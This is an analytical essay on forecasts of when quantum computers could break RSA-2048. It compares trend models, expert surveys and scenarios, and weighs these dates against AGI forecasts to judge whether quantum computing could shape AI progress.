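Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, tried to replace expert opinion with a trend. They needed one measure that combined the number of qubits with their error rate, because a thousand unreliable qubits can be worth less than a hundred good ones. Their index, the generalized logical qubit, estimates how many nearly perfect logical qubits a machine could support with the surface code. It allows fractions, so it also works for machines too small to hold even one. For an error rate p on two-qubit operations, the physical qubits needed for one generalized logical qubit are

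(4 × log(√10 × p / 10^-18) / log(0.01 / p) + 1)²

The 10^-18 is the error rate required of the logical qubit, and 0.01 is the surface code's error threshold. At one error per 1,000 operations, the first logarithm (base 10) is 15.5 and the second is 1, so the result is 63², or about 4,000. The result is about 47,000 at one error per 200 operations and 900 at one per 10,000. Lowering the error rate therefore raises the index sharply, especially near the threshold.

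The forecast set its milestones at an index of 1 for proof-of-concept fault tolerance and 4,100 for a machine that could break RSA-2048. The second figure was based on the number of logical qubits that researchers then thought necessary. At one error per 1,000 operations, the second milestone corresponds to about 16 million physical qubits, close to the 2019 estimate of 20 million.

Sevilla and Riedel collected data on 52 quantum computers from 2003 to mid-2020, but they could calculate the index for only 12 because the others had error rates that were too high or unreported. So they extrapolated the number of qubits and the error rate separately, using 39 superconducting machines. For each measure they kept only the machines that set a new record, fitted a straight line to the logarithms, and combined the two lines to project the index. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeated the procedure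 on 1,000 random resamples of the data. A typical resample contained 11 record qubit counts and six record error rates, so a forecast reaching past 2050 was based on about 17 data points.

The model's 90% range for the first milestone was early 2026 to early 2033, with a median of early 2030. For RSA-2048, the range was mid-2039 to mid-2058 and the median was early 2050. Sevilla and Riedel considered these dates optimistic because the model uses only record results, ignores any trade-off between the number of qubits and their quality, and assumes that exponential progress continues. They presented the early end of the range as a rough limit on how fast progress could be.

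They also tested the method on past data. Trained on data up to 2018, it predicted that the record index for 2019 would be between 0.0013 and 0.08. The true value, 0.0063, was inside that range, but the range was easy to hit because it spanned a factor of 60. The forecast also depended heavily on the choice of data. Starting in 2014 instead of 2007 made it much more optimistic, and fitting all machines instead of only the records made it much more pessimistic.

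### How the 2020 forecast has done

It is now time to check the first milestone. The table shows the index for leading machines, calculated from the qubit counts and error rates that Ivezic lists.

| Machine | Physical qubits | Two-qubit error rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record in 2019, from Sevilla and Riedel | – | – | 0.006 |
| Google Willow | 105 | 0.33% | 0.006 |
| IBM Heron | 156 | 0.25% | 0.014 |
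| Quantinuum Helios (trapped ions) | 98 | 0.08% | 0.030 |

No machine has come near an index of 1, so the prediction that this was unlikely before 2026 was correct. The best superconducting machine has only about doubled the 2019 record in seven years. However, the model combined records from different machines. IBM's 2023 chip had more than 1,000 qubits, and with only one error per 1,000 operations, its index would be about 0.25. The median path, which grows by about 50% a year on average, should be at roughly 0.3 by now. By the model's own method, progress is close to the median, although nobody has built one machine with both that many qubits and that error rate.

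In ordinary language, the first milestone has arguably passed already. Google showed in 2024 that a larger code makes fewer errors, and in July 2026 IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago ran 468 hard operations on 70 logical qubits. The index doesn't count this because it requires a logical error rate of 10^-18, which is far lower than a proof of concept needs. Google's best logical qubit failed about once in 700 cycles. A bet on "fault tolerance before 2026" could have been won or lost depending on the definition it used.

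The index has also become a poor guide to the second milestone because some designs would now break RSA-2048 at values far below 4,100. At one error per 1,000 operations, Gidney's design would need 900,000 physical qubits, an index of about 230, and Iceberg's would need 72,000, an index of 18. If the median hardware path stays the same, replacing the old threshold with Gidney's moves the date from 2050 to about 2043, and using Iceberg's moves it to about 2037. The 2037 date is earlier than the fifth percentile that Sevilla and Riedel had presented as a limit. They had allowed for uncertainty in the hardware trend but treated the threshold as fixed.

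The index also leaves out speed, so Helios scores highest in the table even though trapped-ion gates are slow. Counting qubits without considering their quality would be worse. Engineers at the California Institute of Technology have held 6,100 atoms in an array of lasers. The array would have an index of 1.5 at one error per 1,000 operations, but it is not a working computer.

### Asking experts

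Experts answering a survey can informally weigh falling thresholds and rival hardware. The longest-running survey comes from the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies risks to the financial industry. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, which the institute published in March 2026, gives the answers of 26 experts, who put the chance of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen.

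These ranges are averages of likelihood bands, not confidence intervals. Each expert in the survey chooses a band, such as "unlikely" for under 30% or "likely" for over 70%. The researchers average the low ends of the chosen bands to get the bottom of the range, and the high ends to get the top. If every expert chose "unlikely", the range would be about 5% to 30% even though they agreed completely. The width of a range therefore comes mostly from the width of the questionnaire's bands, and averaging obscures any disagreement among the experts.

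The average reaches 50% around 2036 on the high reading and 2040 on the low one, ten years or more before Sevilla and Riedel's median. The ten-year probability range was 17–31% in the 2023 edition and 19–34% in the 2024 edition, then jumped by about 9 to 15 percentage points in the latest edition. Moving the ten-year window forward by a year explains only a small part of the jump. Gidney's estimate and better error correction probably explain more.

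Some of the jump could also come from changes in who answered. The panel had 37 members in 2023, 32 in 2024 and 26 in the latest edition. In a group of 26, replacing one 5% answer with a 95% answer raises the average by 3.5 points. The organisers invited the experts, mostly researchers in the field, rather than choosing them at random. They know the hardware better than outsiders do, but many of them work on building it and they read the same papers, so their 26 answers provide less evidence than 26 independent ones would.

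Sevilla and Riedel report that in the first edition, in 2019, 22.7% of respondents thought a machine able to break RSA-2048 was likely by 2030, and 50% thought so by 2035. These are shares of experts, not average probabilities, so they can't be compared directly with the later ranges. The 2030 forecasts look too early, because a chip like IBM's would have to grow 600-fold in four years, with a lower error rate, to reach even the 94,000 qubits of Iceberg's revised design.

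### Scenarios

A scenario model fixes a set of assumptions about hardware and algorithms and calculates when the hardware will be able to run the algorithms. Project Eleven, a company that develops tools to protect cryptocurrencies against quantum computers, gives three scenarios, in which a code-breaking machine arrives in 2030, 2033 or 2042. The 12-year spread shows how much the date depends on the assumptions, but the model doesn't assign a probability to each scenario.

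One way to judge the dates is by how quickly hardware would have to grow to meet them. The table starts from a 156-qubit chip in December 2026 and shows how often the number of qubits would have to double to break RSA-2048 by the end of each year.

| Qubits needed | By 2030 | By 2033 | By 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million (2019 estimate) | every 3 months | every 5 months | every 11 months |
| 900,000 (2025 estimate) | every 4 months | every 7 months | every 15 months |
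| 94,000 (May 2026 estimate) | every 5 months | every 9 months | every 21 months |

Forecasts based on past growth vary widely with the period chosen. IBM's chips grew from 53 qubits in 2019 to more than 1,000 in 2023, doubling about every 11 months, before the company returned to smaller chips. From the 53-qubit chip to today's 156-qubit chips, the number doubled only about every four and a half years. Growing from 156 qubits to 94,000 would take eight and a half years at the faster pace, until around 2035, and more than 40 years at the slower one. The slower figure is probably too pessimistic, because it ignores the fall in error rates, and because companies are now planning chips specifically for error correction.

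Forecasts also depend on which kind of encryption is to be broken. Cryptocurrencies protect signatures with 256-bit elliptic-curve codes, whereas RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that their cat-qubit machine would take about an hour to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve code, compared with 3.1 days for RSA-2048. A company concerned with cryptocurrencies can therefore reasonably forecast an earlier date than someone concerned with RSA, and comparisons of their forecasts have to account for this.

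### Who benefits from an early date

Many of the people who produce these estimates gain if others believe the machine is close. Project Eleven's customers have more reason to buy protection if the threat is near. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani, who run the expert survey, both work at evolutionQ, which specialises in security against quantum attacks, and Mosca is its chief executive. Iceberg announced its first estimate together with a $6 million funding round, according to The Quantum Insider's *Trifecta* (2026). Ivezic, one of the most careful critics of Iceberg's figures, runs a consulting firm that advises clients on quantum threats.

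Hardware companies have a similar interest. IonQ, which builds trapped-ion machines, announced that 20,000 of its qubits could break the elliptic-curve code used by Bitcoin in just under 26 days. In the same press release, its chief executive, Niccolo de Masi, said the likely date had moved from the 2030s to the 2020s. IonQ also sells encryption products designed to resist quantum computers, so an early date would benefit both of its businesses.

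Gidney works at Google, which builds quantum computers, but this stake in the result doesn't make his calculation wrong. His estimate lists every assumption and comes with code that others can run. Bias is more likely to affect which assumptions people choose and how they turn a resource estimate into a date.

Security planners also have a good reason to act on early dates. If a code-breaking machine arrives sooner than expected, attackers can read messages they have already stored, while preparing too early wastes only money and effort. The US standards agency NIST plans to deprecate vulnerable encryption after 2030 and disallow it after 2035. Gidney supports that schedule because he prefers security that doesn't depend on progress being slow, though he says he doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030. The deadlines are therefore precautions, and a forecaster who treats them as predictions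 will expect the machine too soon.

### What a code-breaking date says about science

A forecast of when a quantum computer could break RSA-2048 is also a rough forecast for large scientific calculations, because the two tasks need machines of similar size. The table compares the work in a single run of each, using figures from earlier sections for the scientific problems.

| Calculation | Logical qubits | Hard operations per run |
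|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy target, 2028 | at least 100 | about 100,000 |
| Fermi-Hubbard ground state, stripes against superconductivity | about 160 | about 20 million |
| 256-bit elliptic-curve code | 1,462 | 58 million |
| RSA-2048, Gidney's design | 1,399 | about 700 million |
| Cytochrome P450, 58 orbitals | under 481 | over 900 million |
| Department's estimate for broad scientific impact | over 1,000 | about 1 billion |

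Breaking RSA-2048 requires a machine close to the Department of Energy's threshold for broad scientific impact on both measures. It needs about three times as many logical qubits as the cytochrome P450 calculation and slightly fewer hard operations. The May 2026 design for the easy model of the nitrogenase cofactor uses 89,000 physical qubits, almost the same number as Iceberg's revised machine for RSA-2048. The date when a quantum computer could break RSA-2048 is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the date when one could run large chemistry calculations.

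The first scientific uses could come earlier. The Fermi-Hubbard calculation in the table needs about a ninth of the logical qubits and a thirty-fifth of the hard operations that code-breaking does. Webster and colleagues also estimated that finding the ground-state energy on a 16 × 16 grid to a coarser accuracy of half a percent would take 58,000 physical qubits. That is not far below their figure for RSA-2048, but each run would last one to four minutes, so the machine would not have to work reliably for nearly as long.

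Forecasts of a code-breaking quantum computer are a better guide to when the machine will exist than to whether it will be useful. No fast classical method is known for factoring, but classical methods can compete in chemistry, as they did on the nitrogenase cofactor. The machine could therefore arrive on the forecast date when classical computers can already handle every important molecule.

Forecasters may get an earlier signal from a quantum computer breaking a smaller code. Pappalardo and colleagues propose 512-bit Diffie-Hellman, another public-key method, as a test. Classical computers can already break it, but a quantum computer would need every component of the RSA-2048 calculation to do so. Each run would take 208 logical qubits and about 5 million hard operations. That is about 50 times as many operations as the Department of Energy's 2028 target, and less than a hundredth of the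 number in an RSA-2048 run.

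## Whether quantum computers will arrive in time to affect AI

Forecasts for a code-breaking quantum computer range from 2030 to 2058. Such a machine could also run large chemistry calculations, so its date is the best available guide to when quantum computers could contribute much to AI. Forecasts for AI that outperforms most professionals range from the next few years to the second half of the century. Quantum computers can shape the development of that AI only if they arrive first and can contribute something important. Writers on the subject disagree on both points.

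### Predictions of a merger

The boldest predictions come from people who build quantum technology. Hartmut Neven founded and leads Google's quantum AI lab, and Maria Spiropulu, a physicist at Caltech, co-founded a company that develops quantum networks. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, Spiropulu and Neven (2026) predict that AI and quantum computing will merge. They argue that an AI system with access to a quantum computer will be more valuable than one without, because it can solve problems the other can't.

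How much this matters depends on the problem. One of their examples is factoring, which AI on classical computers probably can't learn, because the computation needed seems to grow exponentially with the length of the number. But AI progress doesn't depend on better factoring. They also think an AI with quantum help could plausibly beat a purely classical one at chess or Go, since choosing a move is a kind of optimization, and quantum computers can often find an equally good solution in quadratically fewer steps. A quadratic speedup only helps in long calculations, though. Against a million classical processors, the crossover times calculated earlier ranged from about a day to several decades, far longer than the minutes a chess player has.

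Spiropulu and Neven count at least seventy quantum algorithms that scale better than their classical counterparts, and 320 entries in a recent XPRIZE contest to find useful ones. Tomašev and colleagues, who also work at Google, are more cautious. Their examples of applications that researchers have worked out nearly to the point of use are breaking codes, simulating quantum systems and one optimization problem about polynomials. They write that many real-world problems don't seem "sufficiently quantum shaped", and describe the shortage of concrete applications as an existential risk for the field.

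The argument about data is stronger. Spiropulu and Neven compare a quantum computer to a physics or chemistry lab that people can program to run otherwise impossible experiments. In a fusion experiment, for example, the fuel stays in the relevant state for a billionth of a second or less, and researchers can't measure how its electrons slow down a fast particle. One second of such data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars, so a machine learning model would have to learn from simulations. But these would be simulations of the stopping-power problem, and on the 2023 estimate each would take about two months at 10 microseconds per hard operation. One machine would need about 160 years to produce a training set of 1,000.

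They also expect quantum sensors to pass quantum states directly to a quantum computer. In 2022 Google and several universities showed that processing states this way can reveal some properties from exponentially fewer examples. Faster classical chips could not remove that advantage. But engineers still have to develop suitable sensors and a way to transfer the states, and the method would mainly benefit physics, because text, images and code don't arrive as quantum states.

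In most of these examples, the AI could run on ordinary chips and send jobs to a quantum computer over a network, as it can already do with a supercomputer. That would give scientists most of the benefits without merging the two technologies.

### The skeptics and the analysts

In *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI*, the physicist Orzel (2025) wrote that quantum computing and AI have "basically nothing to do with each other". He argues that quantum computers speed up only problems with the right structure, while today's AI needs a huge number of simple steps on a huge amount of data, which a few slow qubits can't handle. Both fields rely on linear algebra, but he sees no clear sign that AI uses the kind that a quantum computer could speed up.

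The cost estimates for training neural networks support Orzel, but his argument is about running AI models, not producing data for them. He says quantum computers are well suited to predicting how large groups of quantum particles behave, which is the kind of data Spiropulu and Neven want for scientific AI. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether "AI" means a chatbot or a model of molecules. They disagree more sharply about the brain. Spiropulu and Neven suggest that if quantum processes give rise to consciousness, only AI with quantum resources could expand it, while Orzel doubts that such fragile effects play a key role in something as uncontrolled as a living brain.

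Business analysts are split too. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, predicted in August that no company would run a large AI workload on quantum hardware by 2028. It also expects fault-tolerant machines to have too few logical qubits for economically viable AI through 2030. Both predictions are safe because even if IBM and Quantinuum meet their 2029 dates, their machines will have hundreds of logical qubits, and no proposed method for training or running a large model would be worthwhile at that size. The predictions don't cover simulation data for science.

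Forrester, a rival firm, is much more optimistic. Its *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely* projects that quantum computers will break RSA-2048 by 2030. It cites, among other evidence, a "demonstration" that 1,399 logical qubits could do so in under a week. That figure comes from Gidney's 2025 resource estimate, which is a calculation, not an experiment, and Gidney doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030.

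### AI as a tool for building quantum computers

AI could help quantum computers arrive sooner, and the clearest progress so far is in decoding, which uses the results of error checks to work out how to correct errors. Finding the best correction is intractable in general, so practical decoders approximate it. A better approximation makes the same hardware more reliable.

AlphaQubit, a neural network from Google DeepMind, learned from examples how to decode. On data from Google's Sycamore chip, it made about 30% fewer errors than a good fast decoder and about 6% fewer than the most accurate conventional method, which is far too slow for a running machine. Google found in 2024 that each step up in code distance cut errors by a factor of 2.14, so a 30% reduction is equivalent to about half a step. For a logical qubit of distance 51, that would reduce the 5,200 physical qubits needed by about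 200, or 4%. The reduction would be larger if the network's advantage grew with the size of the code.

The first AlphaQubit was too slow to keep up with a superconducting processor. Tomašev and colleagues report that AlphaQubit 2 handles larger codes, has a throughput of under a microsecond, and works on color codes, a promising family that lacked good, fast decoders. That throughput lets it keep up with the stream of error checks, but its reaction time can still be longer than a microsecond. Tomašev and colleagues think the larger benefit may be making new codes usable, because engineers usually avoid codes they can't decode quickly.

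AI also helps to find error-correcting codes. In March 2026, researchers at the company Oratomic, Caltech and Berkeley estimated that a quantum computer with about 10,000 neutral atoms could break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography. Tomašev and colleagues cite the work as an example of using AI agents to discover codes. According to *The CRQC Scorecard* (2026), an analysis on the site PostQuantum, the largest error-correcting code in that work stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 physical ones. This is fewer than four physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with 430 in Gidney's densest storage.

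The estimate also relies on improved circuits from Google and on atoms that can move during the calculation, so AI's share of the saving is unclear. The calculation would take months, and for RSA-2048 the number of atoms rises to between 11,000 and 102,000, depending on the speed required. Nobody has run these codes near that scale. In June 2026 the company IonQ reached break-even with a code of the same general type, meaning that encoded data did no worse than unprotected data, but the test used only 40 ions and four logical qubits.

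The AI-found proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture shows researchers where not to look for exponential speedups, which saves effort but also weakens the case for using quantum computers on large, unstructured datasets. It does not make quantum hardware arrive sooner.

Most of these gains reduce what a quantum computer has to do, or how many qubits it needs. So do the AI-designed circuits described earlier, which cut the resources needed for a cytochrome P450 calculation 2.5-fold and the hard operations for RSA-2048 more than sixfold. Building the machine is a separate problem, and *The CRQC Scorecard* puts the largest deployed superconducting systems at about 1,200 qubits and notes that the refrigeration needed for 100,000 doesn't exist. Quantinuum went from four logical qubits in April 2024 to 48 in late 2025, partly by using fewer physical qubits for each logical one. Even at its current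 ratio of 98 ions to 48 logical qubits, the 1,399 logical qubits in Gidney's design would take nearly 3,000 ions.

AI helps run existing hardware. Tomašev and colleagues describe a method that learns from the error checks and adjusts a processor's control settings while it runs. But AI can't speed up fabrication, wiring and cooling as easily as it speeds up calculation. Suppose a ten-year programme consists of four years of design and six of construction. If AI made design ten times faster, the programme would still take 6.4 years.

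### AI as a substitute

AI also reduces the need for quantum computers. Microsoft's Skala model has an average error of 2.8 kilocalories per mole on a broad chemistry benchmark, and neural networks have handled Fermi-Hubbard grids of 32 × 32 sites.

These results show that learned models work well, but they don't show how many quantum calculations the models would replace. No one has yet used a quantum computer on either problem at that scale, and the hardest cases remain open, such as the molecules on which Skala does worst.

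Learned models can also make a quantum computer more useful. A drug study that needs a million energies would take one machine about 90 years at 48 minutes each. Günther and colleagues used a learned model to reduce the number needed to 10,000, which the same machine could produce in 11 months. AI would make such a study practical, but it would also cut the number of quantum calculations customers need to buy by a factor of 100.

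Spiropulu and Neven accept that classical methods sometimes describe ground states well, but argue that classical AI models have little data on how systems change over time, because experiments often can't capture this in detail. That is the best argument against substitution, but Q-CTRL's experiment showed that it depends on the system. For a chain of 60 sites, classical methods caught up within three months.

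AI may also improve classical methods without modeling molecules itself, by helping to write simulation software, as it did for the 32 × 32 result. Better software pushes back the point at which quantum computers overtake classical ones.

### Comparing the dates

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and forecasters with strong track records. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for the forecasters. The experts put the chance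 at 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, has a much earlier forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best team in the world.

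The table compares these dates with the chance of a quantum computer that could break RSA-2048, based on Mosca and Piani's survey. It counts the survey's ten years from March 2026, when the survey report was published. Each range runs from the pessimistic to the optimistic reading of the experts' answers.

| Year | AI milestone | Chance that a code-breaking machine exists | Source of the figure |
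|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | 3–5% | Interpolated |
| 2030 | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success (median expert) | 11–20% | Interpolated |
| 2036 | None; the survey's ten-year mark | 28–49% | Survey |
| 2047 | AGI (median of the forecasters) | 69–84% | Extrapolated |

The 2027 and 2030 figures lie on a straight line from zero in 2026 to the ten-year figure. This probably overstates the chance in the early years. The previous edition of the survey asked directly about five years, and the average was about 14% on the optimistic reading, compared with 34% for ten years (Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*). The chance for 2027 is close to zero, because no company plans to have a large enough machine by then.

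The 2047 figure extrapolates from the survey's fifteen-year range of 51–70%, assuming that the machine remains as likely to appear in any given year as it is between 2036 and 2041. As a rough check, Mosca and Piani found that 92% of the 26 experts put the chance of the machine appearing within twenty years at about 50% or more, and nearly half put it above 99%. Depending on how the others answered, the average must lie between about 60% and 94%, which is consistent with the extrapolation.

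A code-breaking quantum computer will probably exist before AGI if AGI arrives when the forecasters expect, but almost certainly won't if the AI Futures Project is right. The survey's 2030 date for its AI milestone already looks too late. Its median expert expected AI to manage tasks of 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, and an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

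The quantum survey's dates may be too late, because the experts answered before Iceberg's February estimate and the 10,000-atom design appeared. The dates may also be too early. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), an analysis of the threat to cryptocurrencies, found that expert surveys centre on 2038–2040 while models of hardware progress centre on about 2052. Those models would put the chance by 2047 below 50%. Secret government programmes could make the date earlier, and most of the 22 experts who commented on them thought they could shift it by two years or more.

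Any effect on AI would also come some time after the machine arrives. A quantum computer that arrived in 2036 would need most of a year to produce 10,000 energies, even at 48 minutes each, and chemists would then have to train and test a model. A new chip material would take longer. If it moved from laboratory to factory as slowly as the hafnium insulator did, it would reach AI hardware around 2046, close to the forecasters' median date for AGI.

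The two dates are also linked, although the table treats them as independent. AI that could do the work of the best researchers in 2027 would speed up quantum research too, perhaps by years. In that case, the quantum computer would be a result of advanced AI rather than a cause of it.

### AI's pace without quantum computers

To affect AI, a quantum computer that arrives in time must also add noticeably to progress that is already fast. One measure of that progress is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. Using natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely continuations,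 compared with 2.2 at a loss of 0.8.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If a quantum computer contributed as much improvement as OpenAI made in a typical year between 2022 and 2025, that would equal a year of progress at the old pace but about seven weeks at the new one.

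The new pace can't last until quantum computers arrive. At 0.156 a year, the loss would fall from 0.8 to zero, meaning perfect prediction, in about five years. Text is never perfectly predictable, so the decline has to slow before then. If quantum computers contribute in the late 2030s, the loss will be falling at a different rate by then, and nobody knows what that rate will be.

The sevenfold figure probably overstates how much AI progress as a whole has sped up. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. This matters for the comparison because OpenAI's models improved a great deal between 2023 and late 2025 while their pretraining loss hardly changed.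 The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributes nearly all the progress of those years to later stages of training. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text.

The steep line may also have a one-off cause. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied all the accumulated research at once. If so, the line is steep partly because OpenAI was catching up, and the loss should soon fall more slowly.

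A broader estimate gives a smaller speedup. Lifland and colleagues report that METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI may account for about 80% of the acceleration. At twice the past pace, a quantum computing contribution worth one year of past progress would save six months. The range implies savings of four to nine months. Those savings would be meaningful, but no quantum computer has yet improved a leading language model.

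### Which assumption moves the answer most

The date of advanced AI has by far the largest effect on whether quantum computers come first. The chance that a code-breaking quantum computer already exists is at most 5% if advanced AI arrives in 2027, and between 69% and 84% if it arrives in 2047. Disagreements about quantum hardware matter less. The ten-year chance is 28% on the pessimistic reading of the expert survey and 49% on the optimistic one. *Quantum Horizon* puts the chance by 2035 between about 8% and 24%, depending on how much weight it gives the surveys. Even a sixfold cut in the hard operations needed to break RSA-2048 shifts the code-breaking machine's arrival by a few years at most, because engineers still have to build a machine with tens of thousands of good qubits.

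For anyone who expects advanced AI in the 2040s or later, the main uncertainty shifts from when quantum computers will arrive to whether they can do a calculation that improves AI and that classical computers, aided by AI, can't do well enough. Mosca and Piani's survey doesn't address this question, because it asked only how soon a quantum computer could break RSA-2048 within 24 hours.
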